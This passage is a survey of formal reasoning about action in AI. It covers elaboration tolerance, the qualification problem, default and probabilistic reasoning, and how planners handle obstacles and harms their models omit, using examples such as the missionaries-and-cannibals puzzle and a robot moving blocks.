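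A new fact is difficult to add when it links parts of a program that have no suitable terms in common. McCarthy's travel program would presumably keep airline schedules separate from international politics, so news of a summit in Moscow would require a new interface between them. MAD, a later project related to CCalc, also splits descriptions into modules. According to Texas Action Group, it lets an author redefine a fluent or an action while importing a module, which gives some room to change the vocabulary.

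Abstraction connects the detailed description of the river puzzle with the compact one by dropping names and keeping totals. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* uses such a connection to help find solutions without starting again. This suits elaborations that affect all members of a group equally, such as a larger boat. But if only one missionary can row, the totals are not enough, and someone has to find a new abstraction that tracks the rower.

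Gustafsson and Kvarnström took the opposite approach to the hats. Their theory already had groups and their sizes, and they added individual people as a lower level. Each person's group may vary freely, except that when n people move from one group to another, exactly n individuals must change groups. The existing rules about totals still apply, and the new constraint keeps the two levels consistent. They admit that the result is more complicated than a theory that starts with individuals.

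### When an old law has to be weakened

All these methods depend on an exception or an interface that somebody provided in advance. Varzinczak (2010), in *On Action Theory Change*, considers laws that have no such provision. An agent believes that it can buy coffee from a machine whenever it has a token. Then there is a blackout, and it can't. In the paper's notation, ⟨buy⟩⊤ means that buying is possible and [buy]⊥ means that it is impossible. Suppose that someone simply adds a law about blackouts:

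```
token → ⟨buy⟩⊤         old law
blackout → [buy]⊥      added law
```

The laws don't contradict each other outright. But if the agent had a token during a blackout, buying would be both possible and impossible, so together they imply that no blackout ever happens while the agent has a token. To avoid this absurd conclusion, the old law has to become weaker:

```
token ∧ ¬blackout → ⟨buy⟩⊤
```

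Other discoveries concern an action's results. If the machine runs out of cups, the coffee drains away and the agent doesn't get its hot drink. The law that buying always produces a hot drink must then allow another outcome or apply only when there are cups.

Varzinczak defines operations that make such changes. *Contraction* gives up a law while changing as little else as possible, and *revision* accepts a new law and gives up whatever conflicts with it. Varzinczak measures change as a distance between models. A model is a set of possible states with arrows showing where an action can lead. Giving up the law about tokens means allowing a model in which some state with a token has no arrow for buying.

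The algorithms are correct for *modular* theories, in which the laws about actions rule out no state that the laws about states allow. A theory containing the two coffee laws is not modular if its laws about states allow a blackout while the agent has a token. Varzinczak shows that any theory can be made modular and that the modular version has to be computed at most once.

Contraction removes consequences, which adding a sentence in classical logic never does. CCalc can also lose a conclusion after an addition, but only where the existing rules allow for exceptions. Varzinczak's method doesn't need an exception clause, but it changes the old laws. In McCarthy's terms this is still surgery, though an algorithm performs it. The method can start only after someone has identified the law that failed. Varzinczak doesn't offer a solution to the qualification problem, and gives the example of a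 purchase that fails because the agent's arm is rusty and stuck, a problem nobody foresaw when designing the agent.

### What a count of edits measures

Lee describes the newer CCalc language as "more elaboration tolerant than the old version". The examples support that comparison, since the new language handles simultaneous changes and exceptions that the old one couldn't. It is much harder to say how tolerant any of these languages is, because "no existing line changed" covers a different part of the theory in each encoding:

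| Encoding | McCarthy's variants | What stayed unedited | What the author wrote for each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifschitz | 10 of 19 | The part common to all ten | The lines specific to that variant |
| Lee | 5 presented, plus two boats | The whole basic puzzle, with labelled exceptions | New laws, the exceptions to switch on, and a query |
| Gustafsson and Kvarnström | 19 of 19 | The classes and their methods | New classes or methods, and a new problem instance |

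A simple measure would count the edits to existing lines over a fixed list of variants, but it would give a perfect score to a theory with nothing in its common part, because there would be nothing to edit. Counting added lines as well would penalise that theory, but the score would still depend on the list and on how much each notation fits on a line. The measure would also miss mistakes such as the five-step plan, which required no edits.

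A fairer test would have one person finish a theory and another choose the changes afterwards. The person making the changes would record the additions, the edits and any wrong answers. Some tests have used problems set by other people. In *Representing the Zoo World and the Traffic World*, Akman, Erdoğan and colleagues (2004) encoded two domains that Erik Sandewall had proposed. Gustafsson and Kvarnström also modelled the traffic domain, in which cars drive through a network of roads. These tests show that the languages can describe more than a river crossing, but not how well a finished description takes a change its author didn't expect. Lee's second boat is a closer test of that, because it was not on McCarthy's list and immediately revealed two missing conditions, although the same person chose the change and made the repair.

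## What the agent can conclude when an action fails

Lee found the gaps in the river-crossing laws by thinking about a second boat, before anyone had relied on a plan that used one. An agent that is already acting usually discovers a missing condition when an action fails. What it can conclude from the failure depends on whether its model describes the obstacle, lists possible causes, or does neither.

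### A lost ticket in London

In the easiest case, someone tells the agent about an obstacle that its model can already describe. McCarthy (2001), in *Overcoming an Unexpected Obstacle*, gives the example of a trip from Glasgow to Moscow by way of London. These are the main axioms, slightly simplified:

```
succeeds(a, s) ↔ every precondition of a holds in s
succeeds(a, s) ∧ causes(a, p) → holds(p, result(a, s))
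holds(p, s) ∧ ¬noninertial(p, a) → holds(p, result(a, s))

precond(at x, fly(x, y))                  causes(fly(x, y), at y)
precond(hasticket, fly(x, y))             causes(loseticket, not hasticket)
precond(existsflight(x, y), fly(x, y))    causes(buyticket, hasticket)
```

An action has its effects if all its preconditions hold, and a fact stays true unless it is "noninertial" with respect to the action. In the initial situation, S0, the traveller is in Glasgow with a ticket, and both flights exist. Another predicate, occurs(e, s), covers events outside the plan, such as losing the ticket. These events take effect before the next action begins.

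The program circumscribes *causes*, *precond*, *noninertial* and *occurs*, and lets *holds* vary. Minimising *precond* makes the three listed conditions the only ones required for flying. Minimising *causes* and *noninertial* limits what each action changes, and minimising *occurs* rules out unplanned events between the flights. The program can then show that flying to London and then to Moscow gets the traveller to Moscow.

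McCarthy then adds one fact:

```
occurs(loseticket, result(fly(Glasgow, London), S0))
```

The traveller now has no ticket for the second flight, so the program can no longer show that the plan works. But it can show that a longer plan works, in which the traveller buys a ticket in London before flying on. All the earlier premises are still in place.

The program relied on a lot of supplied information. The ticket was a listed precondition, the axioms already covered losing and buying one, and the news of the loss came from outside the program. McCarthy also called the note tentative, because he had modified a formalism by Lifschitz and had heard that the modification was incorrect. As printed, the axioms have at least one odd consequence. After the first flight, the traveller is in both Glasgow and London, because no axiom removes the traveller from Glasgow.

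The same note mentions conditions that nobody would want to list for air travel, such as that the traveller is wearing clothes, can walk and speaks English. McCarthy considered grouping them under a single abnormality, ab7, and making its absence a precondition for flying. But the program would still have to mention every condition when it circumscribed ab7. Also, if the traveller couldn't walk and needed a wheelchair, ab7 would be true, and the program could no longer rely on its absence to assume that the traveller was dressed and spoke English. McCarthy suggested recording the exceptions separately and requiring only that none remain unresolved, but he didn't work out the details.

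### A block that won't move

Suppose instead that nobody tells the agent what went wrong. The robot in Thielscher's glue example sees that blocks A and B are clear, tries to put A on B, and fails. Its theory lists two abnormalities that would prevent the move, so it can deduce that A is immovable or the gripper is faulty. The program has to give up only one of its two default assumptions to stay consistent, so A is immovable in some of its extensions (stable sets of beliefs) and the gripper is faulty in others. The robot can conclude only that exactly one of these things is wrong.

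If the theory included more possible causes, the robot would have more explanations to choose from, and it may need to settle on one before it can make a new plan. Thielscher lets the robot's designer rank the defaults, using an extension of Reiter's logic by Gerhard Brewka and Jussi Rintanen. The makers of toy blocks presumably make them movable, so the designer can give "this block is movable" priority over "the gripper works". The robot then concludes that its gripper is faulty.

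This choice affects what the robot does next, because abnormalities persist in Thielscher's theory. A robot that attributes the failure to its gripper will expect to be unable to move any block, while one that attributes it to block A will expect to move all the others. The program chooses between these explanations by their ranking, without a test. But if the robot also learns that it could have moved another block in the same situation, the gripper must have been working, and the program concludes that A is immovable.

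So far the move has been physically impossible, which Thielscher calls a *strong* qualification. With a *weak* qualification, the robot can carry out the action, but the usual effect doesn't follow. For example, a slippery block may fall from the gripper on the way. Thielscher writes strong qualifications into the rule for when an action is possible, and weak ones into the rule for what the action does. Suppose that A is on B and the robot moves it towards C. If the robot then sees that A isn't on C, it can deduce that A isn't transportable and is now on the table. It can deduce the location because Thielscher assumes, for simplicity, that a dropped block always lands on the table.

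A robot can also drop a block that isn't slippery. Thielscher uses the term *accident* for a failure that doesn't normally recur, and the program assumes by default that no accidents happen. One accident should be a better explanation than a slippery block, but two in a row should be a worse one. A ranking of single defaults can't express this, so Thielscher extends the logic to rank *sets* of defaults. When the robot first drops block A, it assumes an accident and predicts that a second attempt will succeed. If it drops A again, it concludes that A was never transportable.

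The 2001 article reports that a logic program for FLUX, a language for programming robots, could plan on the assumption that actions succeed and reason about that assumption after a failure. It states that the system controlled robots successfully but gives no results, such as how many actions failed or how often the robot identified the cause and recovered. *A Robot Control System Integrating Reactive Control, Reasoning, and Execution Monitoring* (Großmann, Henschel and Thielscher, 2003) describes a system that also uses probabilistic information from the robot's sensors when an action fails. The 2001 examples rely on the designer's ranking instead.

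### A drunk passenger and an armed one

*Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2000) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" differently. A strongly qualified action definitely fails, while a weakly qualified one may or may not succeed. In the paper's example, three businessmen try to board a flight to Stockholm. Erik is sober and unarmed, Boris has a gun in his pocket, and Dimiter is drunk, which airport security may or may not notice.

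Each man has a fluent poss_board, which is true by default at every moment. A gun in the pocket makes it false, so Boris, who has one, can't board. Being drunk only suspends the default, so poss_board can be true or false for Dimiter, who is drunk. The program predicts that Erik boards and Boris doesn't, and makes no prediction about Dimiter. If someone later sees Dimiter on the plane, the program can infer that nothing prevented him from boarding.

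The two distinctions are independent. Thielscher's distinction is about what a failure consists of, while Kvarnström and Doherty's is about how certain it is. If a block is certain to slip from the gripper, the action is weakly qualified in Thielscher's sense and strongly qualified in theirs.

The treatments also differ in what happens once an obstacle is gone. In Kvarnström and Doherty's, if Boris throws the gun away, poss_board returns to its default and he can board. Thielscher's abnormalities persist until something ends them, which suits glue better than a gun in a pocket. But Kvarnström and Doherty acknowledge that Thielscher's approach can handle some cases of inferring the cause of a failure. They restrict their own to planning and prediction, and don't claim a complete method for inferring from later observations that an action must have failed.

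After an action fails, the agent has to plan from the resulting situation. Kvarnström and Doherty compare what earlier theories imply about this situation. In Lifschitz's 1987 theory and in Ginsberg and Smith's, a failed action changes nothing. In McCarthy's 1986 version, anything the action would normally have affected may now have any value. In Thielscher's 1996 version, no statement is true after a failed action, not even a tautology. None of these would help a robot find a block it had dropped. In Kvarnström and Doherty's own logic, a failed action normally changes nothing, but whoever writes the domain description can specify another result. For example, a passenger whom security turns away may end up in jail.

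### Turning the key of a broken car

Sometimes no rule in the model explains what happened. Kakas, Michael and Miller address this case in *Modular-E* (2005) by dividing the qualification problem in two. *Endogenous* qualifications follow from the model's rules, while *exogenous* ones are due to factors the model doesn't represent. Their logic, Modular-E, uses exogenous causes only when the model's own rules can't explain the observations.

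They build up an example about a car in stages:

```
Stage A    TurnKey causes Running
           TurnKey occurs-at 1

Stage B    always ¬(Broken ∧ Running)

Stage C    Break causes Broken
           Broken causes ¬Running
           Break occurs-at 1
```

Each stage adds to the one before. At stage C, someone turns the key and someone breaks the car at the same moment.

| Facts | What follows about the car after time 1 |
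|---|---|
| A | It is running |
| A and B | Either it is running and not broken, or it is broken and not running |
| A and B; running at time 2 | It is not broken, and wasn't when the key turned |
| A and B; not running at time 2 | It is broken |
| A, B and C | It is broken and not running |
| A, B and C; running at time 2 | Contradiction |

Stage B adds a one-line constraint and leaves the law about the key unchanged. With this constraint, turning the key no longer starts the car if the car is broken.

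The same mechanism can block one effect of an action and allow another. In a second example, a promotion brings a big salary and a large office, but nobody gets a large office while the building is overcrowded. Modular-E predicts that an employee promoted then gets only the salary.

However, at stage B the agent can no longer conclude that the car will start, as it could at stage A. Once the model allows for broken cars, the agent has to leave open whether this one is broken. McCarthy wanted an agent to assume that the car is sound until there is a reason to doubt it. The 2005 logic makes this kind of assumption only about exogenous obstacles, so someone has to state separately that the car isn't broken. *A Unified Argumentation-Based Framework for Knowledge Qualification* (Michael and Kakas, 2011) describes a later framework that accepts such defaults. In one example, the program assumes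 that birds aren't magic unless a spell has made them so.

### Free will

Suppose a theory treats the law that turning the key starts the car and the constraint that a broken car can't run as equally strict. It then implies, absurdly, that if the agent is going to turn the key tomorrow, the car can't be broken today, because turning the key would make a broken car run. Kvarnström and Doherty describe a similar mistake. If a theory states that there are never guns on planes and assumes that boarding always succeeds, it implies that any passenger who tries to board has no gun.

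Kakas and colleagues prove that Modular-E avoids this and call the property "free will". Suppose the agent attempts any actions from some time after the last observation, and these attempts are added to the facts. For every model of the original facts, some model of the enlarged set agrees with it about everything up to that time. An agent's decision to try something therefore doesn't rule out any possibility about the past.

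They also prove that if the constraints are consistent with each other, laws and attempted actions can never produce a contradiction without an observation. So when the facts become contradictory, the agent knows that something it observed conflicts with what its model predicts.

This depends on a thorough treatment of indirect effects. If the logic missed some way in which one law can block another, the agent would attribute a failure to an outside cause when the model could have explained it. Modular-E therefore covers the possible orders in which simultaneous effects could occur. For example, suppose that the car at stage C has an alarm that goes off if the engine runs even for an instant. The car ends up broken whichever effect comes first, but the alarm sounds only if the engine starts before the damage stops it, so Modular-E allows outcomes both with and without the alarm.

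### Minimising unexplained failure

The last row of the table is a contradiction of the kind that an observation can produce. By the laws of stage C the car should be broken and silent, but it is running. To deal with this, Kakas and colleagues add a condition to each causal law:

```
Break  and normal-1 causes Broken
Broken and normal-2 causes ¬Running
```

"Normal-1" stands for all the unknown conditions that the first law needs, and "normal-2" does the same for the second. Under the rule of *minimising unexplained failure*, the program assumes that these conditions hold and gives up as few of them as the observations require. When the car is running at time 2, giving up either condition removes the contradiction, so the agent can't tell which law failed. It can conclude that the car isn't broken, because the constraint from stage B has no exceptions.

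The agent also has to decide what the failure means for other actions. Modular-E leaves this to a "recovery policy", which the designer chooses in advance for each domain. The program may treat only the failed law as unreliable, or all laws with the same effect, or all laws that the same action triggers. In the basic version, a law that has failed once will keep failing, but the designer can treat the failure as an accident instead.

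An exogenous label records a gap in the model but doesn't fill it. Suppose the car doesn't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe, and the model contains only stage A. If the vocabulary includes potatoes and tailpipes, the potato is an *unlisted condition*. The agent may have a record of seeing it, but no rule connects it with starting the car, so the agent concludes only that conditions weren't normal for the law about the key. If the vocabulary has no word for tailpipes, the obstacle is an *inexpressible condition*, and the agent reaches the same conclusion. The agent can't plan to remove the potato in either case, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two gaps, although they need different repairs.

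(The definitions are slightly ambiguous here. Kakas and colleagues first describe endogenous qualifications as those "expressible in the known domain language", which would include the potato that the agent has seen. But the logic can use only what the rules express, so in practice an unlisted condition counts as exogenous.)

The rule also makes the agent favour causes that are already in the model. At stage B, the agent concludes that a car that doesn't start is broken, because "broken" explains the failure without any exogenous cause. If the real cause is a potato, the agent will be wrong, no matter how rarely cars break or how often people put potatoes in tailpipes. Adding one possible obstacle to the model can therefore make the agent's explanations worse, since at stage A it would have concluded that the cause was unknown.

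The 2005 version can explain why an expected change didn't happen by giving up a law, but it can't explain an unexpected change. In Kautz's example, a car disappears from the parking lot although no action in the story moves it. Fluents in Modular-E change only through causal laws, so giving up a law can't account for the disappearance, and the contradiction remains.

Michael and Kakas later handled such cases by allowing *exogenous arguments*, which appeal to reasons outside the agent's theory and can override the assumption that facts persist. The program uses as few of them as possible. *Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo 2005) instead introduces "dummy actions", which stand in for events the agent doesn't know about. A dummy action can account for the car's absence, but it doesn't specify who took the car or where it is now. Like the exogenous label in Modular-E, it indicates where an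 explanation is missing.

### The dispute over what the problem is

Some well-known work on "the qualification problem" addresses a narrower question than McCarthy's, namely which preconditions for each action follow from general constraints on how the world can be. Ginsberg and Smith's method works out the possible results of an action and discards those that violate a constraint marked as able to block the action. If no result is left, the action fails and nothing changes. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter, in *State Constraints Revisited* (1994), convert the constraints into preconditions beforehand, so a program can look up whether an action is possible.

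Thielscher objects that this "narrowed" the problem. The implied conditions become ordinary preconditions, which the program has to prove before it can rely on a plan. Even if a program derives the need for a clear tailpipe from a fact about exhausts, the driver still has to prove each morning that the tailpipe is clear. McCarthy had asked how the driver could reasonably assume this without looking.

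Vo and Foo agree that Lin and Reiter solved only a special case. In their example, shooting someone kills the victim only if the gun works, the shooter doesn't miss, the victim isn't wearing a bullet-proof jacket and no alien interferes with the bullet. No set of constraints implies a complete list of such conditions.

Thielscher counts Ginsberg and Smith among those who narrowed the problem, whereas Vo and Foo credit them with formalising McCarthy's original version. Both descriptions are partly right, since Ginsberg and Smith did address McCarthy's long lists of conditions, but only for conditions that the language can express.

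Kvarnström and Doherty raise a different objection to deriving preconditions from constraints. In one of Lin and Reiter's examples, a robot paints blocks for an emperor who allows at most one yellow block at a time. The constraint makes it impossible to paint a second block yellow. This is useful for planning, since the robot will avoid the action, but it gives the wrong prediction. If the robot tried to paint a second block yellow, it would succeed and break the emperor's rule. Kvarnström and Doherty suggest letting the action succeed and using a separate fluent to flag the result as a fault.

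Vo and Foo also criticise the broader theories, including Thielscher's, for attaching qualifications to whole actions rather than to particular effects. If the victim is wearing a bullet-proof jacket, the shot still makes a noise and uses up a cartridge. The criticism applies to the basic form of Thielscher's theory, but his weak qualifications already limit an action's effects without making the action impossible. Vo and Foo make this distinction from the start, giving each possible effect its own assumption that nothing unusual prevents it.

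Thielscher's test also counts against part of Modular-E. At stage B the agent can't predict that the car will start unless it can establish that the car isn't broken, a requirement McCarthy wanted to avoid. *Modular-E and the role of elaboration tolerance in solving the qualification problem* (2010) defines the endogenous problem as properly accounting for causal knowledge that is widely distributed and may conflict, which means combining rules that somebody has already written. Only the exogenous half of Modular-E lets the agent rely on an action despite obstacles it hasn't ruled out.

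## Probability, stakes and harm: what default assumptions leave out

An agent that relies on an action despite obstacles it hasn't ruled out is taking a risk. In 1980 McCarthy gave two reasons for not starting by assigning probabilities to those obstacles. With probabilities, a program could ignore a bridge because it is unlikely, and a sea monster because it is even less likely.

One reason was that nobody can seriously assign a probability to the situation as a whole. There are no records from which to estimate how often missionaries and cannibals at a river have a bridge nearby. The other reason, which McCarthy thought more important, was that people picture the normal crossing before bridges or sea monsters occur to them. A calculation of probabilities begins with a sample space, the list of possibilities to which probabilities are assigned, but people usually "don't even introduce the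 sample space" that would contain bridges and sea monsters. So whatever a program knows about probabilities, it needs some way to get from the stated facts to the normal picture. McCarthy thought the same objection applied to fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth.

### A success rate without a list of obstacles

An agent can, however, know how likely an action is to succeed without listing what could go wrong. Tenenberg and Weber (1992), in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, propose counting how often the action has succeeded. If the car has started on 95% of the occasions when someone turned the key, all the obstacles together account for the other 5%. That figure covers dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and causes nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. It therefore allows for conditions that the agent has not listed or cannot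 express, which no default rule does.

New facts can raise or lower the estimated probability. In one example, a car starts 95% of the time in general, 70% of the time in cold weather, and 90% of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. Each fact narrows the *reference class*, the set of past cases the agent predicts from. The agent prefers the narrowest class, unless its figure is vaguer than that of a wider class.

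This last rule can lead the agent to ignore relevant evidence. Suppose the agent sees a potato in the tailpipe but has no statistics about potatoes. It knows only that the success rate for cars with a potato in the tailpipe is between 0 and 1. This is vaguer than the general figure, so the agent goes back to 95% and expects the car to start. The general figure includes potatoes at their usual frequency, but seeing one doesn't change the agent's estimate. Similarly, glue made no difference to the robot when no rule connected it with moving blocks.

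Counting how often an action succeeds therefore answers McCarthy's point about the sample space for familiar actions, but less well for unfamiliar ones. An agent that meets the six people by the river could use the general success rate of rowboat crossings, but it needs something other than those statistics to determine that this is an ordinary crossing.

### Five hundred small risks

Suppose that 500 things could each stop a boat from crossing, that each has a probability of 1/1000, and that they are independent. It is reasonable to assume of any one of them that it is absent. The probability that all of them are absent is

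```
(1 − 1/1000)^500 ≈ 0.61
```

A program that assumes as few obstacles as possible concludes that the crossing will succeed. It would reach the same conclusion if only five such obstacles were possible, when the probability of success would be 99.5%. In this kind of reasoning, adding more assumptions does not make the conclusion any less certain.

Tenenberg and Weber show that if a program assumes each morning that the car will start, it can conclude that the car will always start and the battery will never die, which would make buying jumper cables pointless. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of two successful starts is about 90%, and the chance of fourteen in a row is slightly less than half.

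Philosophers know this difficulty as the *lottery paradox*, after an example by Henry Kyburg. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, found the same pattern in Theorist, a program for default reasoning. The program is given the fact that Tweety is a bird and a list of the kinds of bird there are. Emus and penguins are exceptions because they don't fly, hummingbirds because of their size, and sandpipers because they nest on the ground. By assuming that Tweety is normal in each respect, the program rules out every kind except canaries and concludes that Tweety is a canary. If we add that canaries are unusually brightly coloured, every kind of bird is exceptional in some way, so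 Tweety must be too. In one minimal model, Tweety's only abnormality is that it doesn't fly, so the program can no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

Poole proved that no system of default reasoning can have all four of these properties:

| Property | Systems that lack it |
|---|---|
| Given only "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it concludes that Tweety flies | Circumscription and other methods based on minimal models |
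| If it concludes *a* and concludes *b*, it concludes "*a* and *b*" | Many systems based on probability |
| It accepts "either *a* or *b*" as a fact, along with any defaults that don't directly conflict | Inheritance systems, which reason about categories and subcategories |
| It never concludes anything that it knows to be false | None that Poole knew of |

The lottery example proves this. If a system is given a default that each ticket loses and the fact that some ticket wins, the first two properties lead it to conclude that every ticket loses, which contradicts that fact. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argues that John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning fails for the same reason.

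Suppose a program using circumscription has assumed that the whole boat is sound, and is then told that at least one of the 500 obstacles is present, but not which one. There are now 500 minimal models, each with a different obstacle, so the program can no longer conclude that any particular obstacle is absent. Yet the probability of each has risen only from 1 in 1000 to about 1 in 394. In Poole's legal version, a program presumes people innocent, and the court knows that somebody committed the crime. The program can't conclude that Judge Jones is innocent, only that Judge Jones and Jack the Ripper aren't both guilty.

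A system that gives up the second property can believe, for each obstacle, that it is absent without believing that all of them are absent. This is closer to how a sensible person would think about the boat. But a plan works only if none of the obstacles is present, so the agent needs to estimate their combined risk.

*Probabilistic Semantics for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Pearl, 1989) surveys ways of defining defaults in terms of probability. In the best-known version, Judea Pearl's own, "birds fly" means that a bird flies with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. A conclusion follows if its probability approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

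If each of 500 possible obstacles has probability at most ε, the probability that none is present is at least 1 − 500ε. This bound approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so the program may conclude that the boat will cross. But if ε is really 1/1000, the bound is only 50%. In a lottery with 500 tickets, one of which must win, some ticket has at least a 1/500 chance of winning, so the default that each ticket will lose contradicts the facts once ε is smaller than that. Poole observes that the method requires exceptions to be infinitesimally rare, and that flightless birds are more common than this.

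Poole also describes a reading of defaults on which the paradox can't arise. "Birds fly" may be a convention that speakers must say so when they mention a bird that can't fly. Anyone who describes Tweety without mentioning an exception has then guaranteed that there is none. McCarthy's puzzle relies on such a convention. A single promise covers all 500 obstacles, so they can safely be assumed absent together. Nobody has made such a promise about a real boat, so the risks from the individual obstacles add up.

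### When a check is worth making

Even an accurate probability doesn't determine what an agent should do. In an addendum to the 1980 paper, McCarthy describes someone who wants to catch a train at a station on the far side of the tracks. If a train *might* be coming, they should take the bridge instead of walking across the tracks. But they shouldn't conclude that a train *is* coming, because they would then think they had missed it and give up.

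Neither default gives the right behaviour. Assuming that there is no train sends the traveller across the tracks, and assuming that there is one sends the traveller home. What should change the action is the bare possibility. In the nonmonotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, one can write this directly:

```
M on(train, tracks) → ¬safe-to-cross(tracks)
```

M means "it is possible that", in the sense that the program's other beliefs don't rule it out. McCarthy suggested replacing this test with a schema like the one for circumscription. If the program can find an interpretation of "on" that satisfies the axioms about trains and puts a train on the tracks, it concludes that crossing is unsafe. He acknowledged that circumscription "doesn't deal with possibility directly". Circumscribing *safe-to-cross* would make crossing count as safe only if the facts require it, but he thought this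 might not be completely satisfactory.

A rule about possibility is also too blunt to apply everywhere. A leak is possible in any boat that nobody has inspected, so the corresponding rule for leaks would keep the agent on the bank. Somebody therefore has to decide which obstacles the agent should assume absent and which should change its behaviour merely by being possible. Two numbers that minimisation doesn't use, the probability and the loss, provide a way to decide:

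```
check if  p × L > c

p   probability that the obstacle is present
L   loss from going ahead if it is, compared with
    what the agent would have done had it known
c   cost of the check
```

(This assumes that the check always finds the obstacle. If it finds it only some of the time, the left side shrinks in proportion.)

Suppose a boat has a 1/1000 chance of a bad leak, and checking for one takes a minute. On a shallow pond, a leak would mean twenty minutes of wading and drying off. The expected loss is about one second, so the rower should get in without checking. On a fast, cold river, a leak might take forty years, or about 21 million minutes, off the rower's life. The expected loss is then about two weeks, so the minute of checking is worthwhile. Circumscription gives the same answer in both cases because the facts about the boat, and therefore the minimal models, are the same. The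 same formula applies to the bridge over the tracks, where c is the extra time it takes to walk over it.

Small risks can also justify a general check when they don't justify checking for each one separately. In the boat example with 500 possible obstacles, suppose a failed crossing wastes 500 minutes. Inspecting for one obstacle saves at most half a minute on average, so it isn't worth a minute's work. But a five-minute trial near the bank, if it would reveal any of the obstacles, saves nearly 200 minutes on average. The trial also doesn't require a list of obstacles. Rowing a few strokes reveals a missing rowlock even to an agent that has no word for rowlocks, though it won't reveal a problem that exists only in midstream.

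McCarthy had left open whether a program should carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it. The formula gives the program a basis for choosing, but the program still needs defaults. To compare p × L with c for an obstacle, the agent has to think of the obstacle first, which also takes time. An agent that evaluated every conceivable obstacle before deciding which to ignore would save no time by ignoring them. Thielscher credits Charles Elkan's *On solving the qualification problem* (1995) with pointing out that this computational side of the problem is as important as how to represent qualifications.

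Tenenberg and Weber propose a compromise in which the agent starts from a general success rate and adds conditions in order of how much they change the estimate, stopping when it runs out of time. This helps with accuracy, but the order doesn't depend on how large the loss could be. A condition that hardly changes the chance of success may still kill the rower, so it should come early.

### A one-in-ten chance of theft

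In the theft variant of the river puzzle, a cannibal alone in the boat has a 1/10 chance of stealing it. McCarthy wrote that a program should infer a 0.9 probability that Amarel's plan succeeds. He gave no derivation, and counting the crossings leads to other answers.

Amarel's eleven-crossing plan puts a cannibal alone in the boat four times, always on the way back:

```
310 → 321     300 → 311     020 → 031     010 → 021
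```

At least two cannibals have to share these trips. The cannibal who makes the 300 → 311 trip ends up on the first bank. Another cannibal then returns there with a missionary, which leaves only the third cannibal on the far bank to make the 020 → 031 trip.

If the 1/10 applies separately to each crossing, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If instead each cannibal has a 1/10 chance of being a thief, who steals any boat when alone in it, the probability depends only on the number of different rowers. It is 0.81 with two rowers and about 0.73 with three. The three-digit states don't show which cannibal is rowing, so they don't determine which probability applies. The plan succeeds with probability 0.9 only if the risk is a single event that covers the whole journey, for instance if either all the cannibals are thieves or none is.

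McCarthy knew that the wording was ambiguous. He mentioned two readings, theft on a particular occasion and being a thief by character. He also noted that cannibals have to be alone in the boat several times, and suggested a formula that makes probabilities independent by default. But with that default, neither reading gives 0.9.

The ambiguity affects which plan is best. Missionaries can make the first and last return trips instead:

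331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 111 → 000

This also takes eleven crossings, but a cannibal is alone in the boat only twice, on the two trips that no solution can avoid.

| What the 1/10 applies to | Amarel's plan | Missionaries return first and last |
|---|---|---|
| The journey as a whole | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each cannibal's character | 0.81 with two lone rowers, 0.73 with three | 0.81 |
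| Each crossing alone | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The second plan is never worse, and it is much better if each crossing carries its own risk. A program that assumes by default that cannibals don't steal would rate the two plans equally. A program that uses probabilities could distinguish them only if someone had specified what the 1/10 refers to. McCarthy says elsewhere in the paper that a formalism may accept an elaboration whose consequences aren't fully determined. The English sentence here is easy to accept, but it leaves out how the risks are connected, and neither a default nor a single probability can supply that information.

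### Reaching the goal and doing damage

All the methods so far evaluate a plan by whether it works. They don't account for the harm a plan can do even when it works exactly as predicted, because qualifications concern only what might keep an action from having its intended effect.

Ginsberg and Smith ask what happens if a robot moves a block to a place that another block occupies. The second block may stop the move, or the robot's arm may be powerful enough to squash it or knock it aside. If the arm does so, the move succeeds. Greater strength therefore removes some qualifications on the robot's actions, but it also lets the robot do more damage.

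Their household example shows how a model can omit a harm. Two ducts in the floor ventilate a room, and a plant already covers one of them. A robot can move an object if nothing is on top of it and its destination is clear and not rounded. Suppose its goal is to put the television on the other duct. Every precondition holds and the move succeeds, but the room becomes stuffy because both ducts are now covered.

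In the original model, the program can predict that moving the television onto the duct will make the room stuffy, because a rule links stuffiness to both ducts being blocked. But the rule doesn't prevent the move, so the program keeps the same plan unless the goal includes fresh air. If someone deletes the rule but keeps the word "stuffy", the program wrongly predicts that the air will stay fresh, because it treats anything an action isn't known to change as unchanged. If the word is missing too, the program makes no prediction about the air. In all three cases, the plan puts the television on the duct.

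Leaving a harm out of a model can make a damaging plan look better, as the river puzzle shows. The shortest safe plan takes eleven crossings, but a planner whose model lacks the rule about outnumbering can get all six people across in nine, and will choose the shorter plan. Every nine-crossing plan leaves some missionaries outnumbered along the way. Amarel's goal, 000, wouldn't reveal the problem, because it requires only that nobody be left on the first bank, which is also true if the cannibals have eaten the missionaries.

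Success rates don't help either, because an agent that counts how often its moves succeed will count a move that makes the room stuffy as a success. It could record damage separately and add the expected damage to the losses it weighs before acting, but only for the kinds of damage someone has decided to record.

An omitted harm is also harder to discover than an omitted qualification. When a missing rowlock stops the boat, the agent's plan fails, so it knows that its model is wrong somewhere. In the television example, the agent achieves its goal. It will discover that its prediction was false only if it can represent stuffiness and happens to check the air. Otherwise its observations agree with its model, and methods such as Modular-E, which look for a missing cause only when the two conflict, won't find the omission.

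## How present open-world planners handle what their models omit

Planning researchers still study actions that fail for reasons their models leave out, but mostly under other names. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), for example, uses "situation" for an unforeseen state of the world that could keep a robot from completing a task "using a solution that normally works". This is close to McCarthy's idea of a qualification, though he used "situation" for any state of the universe.

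Some of these planners assume that what the model includes is correct and that only some facts are unknown. Others are designed for cases where the model itself is wrong.

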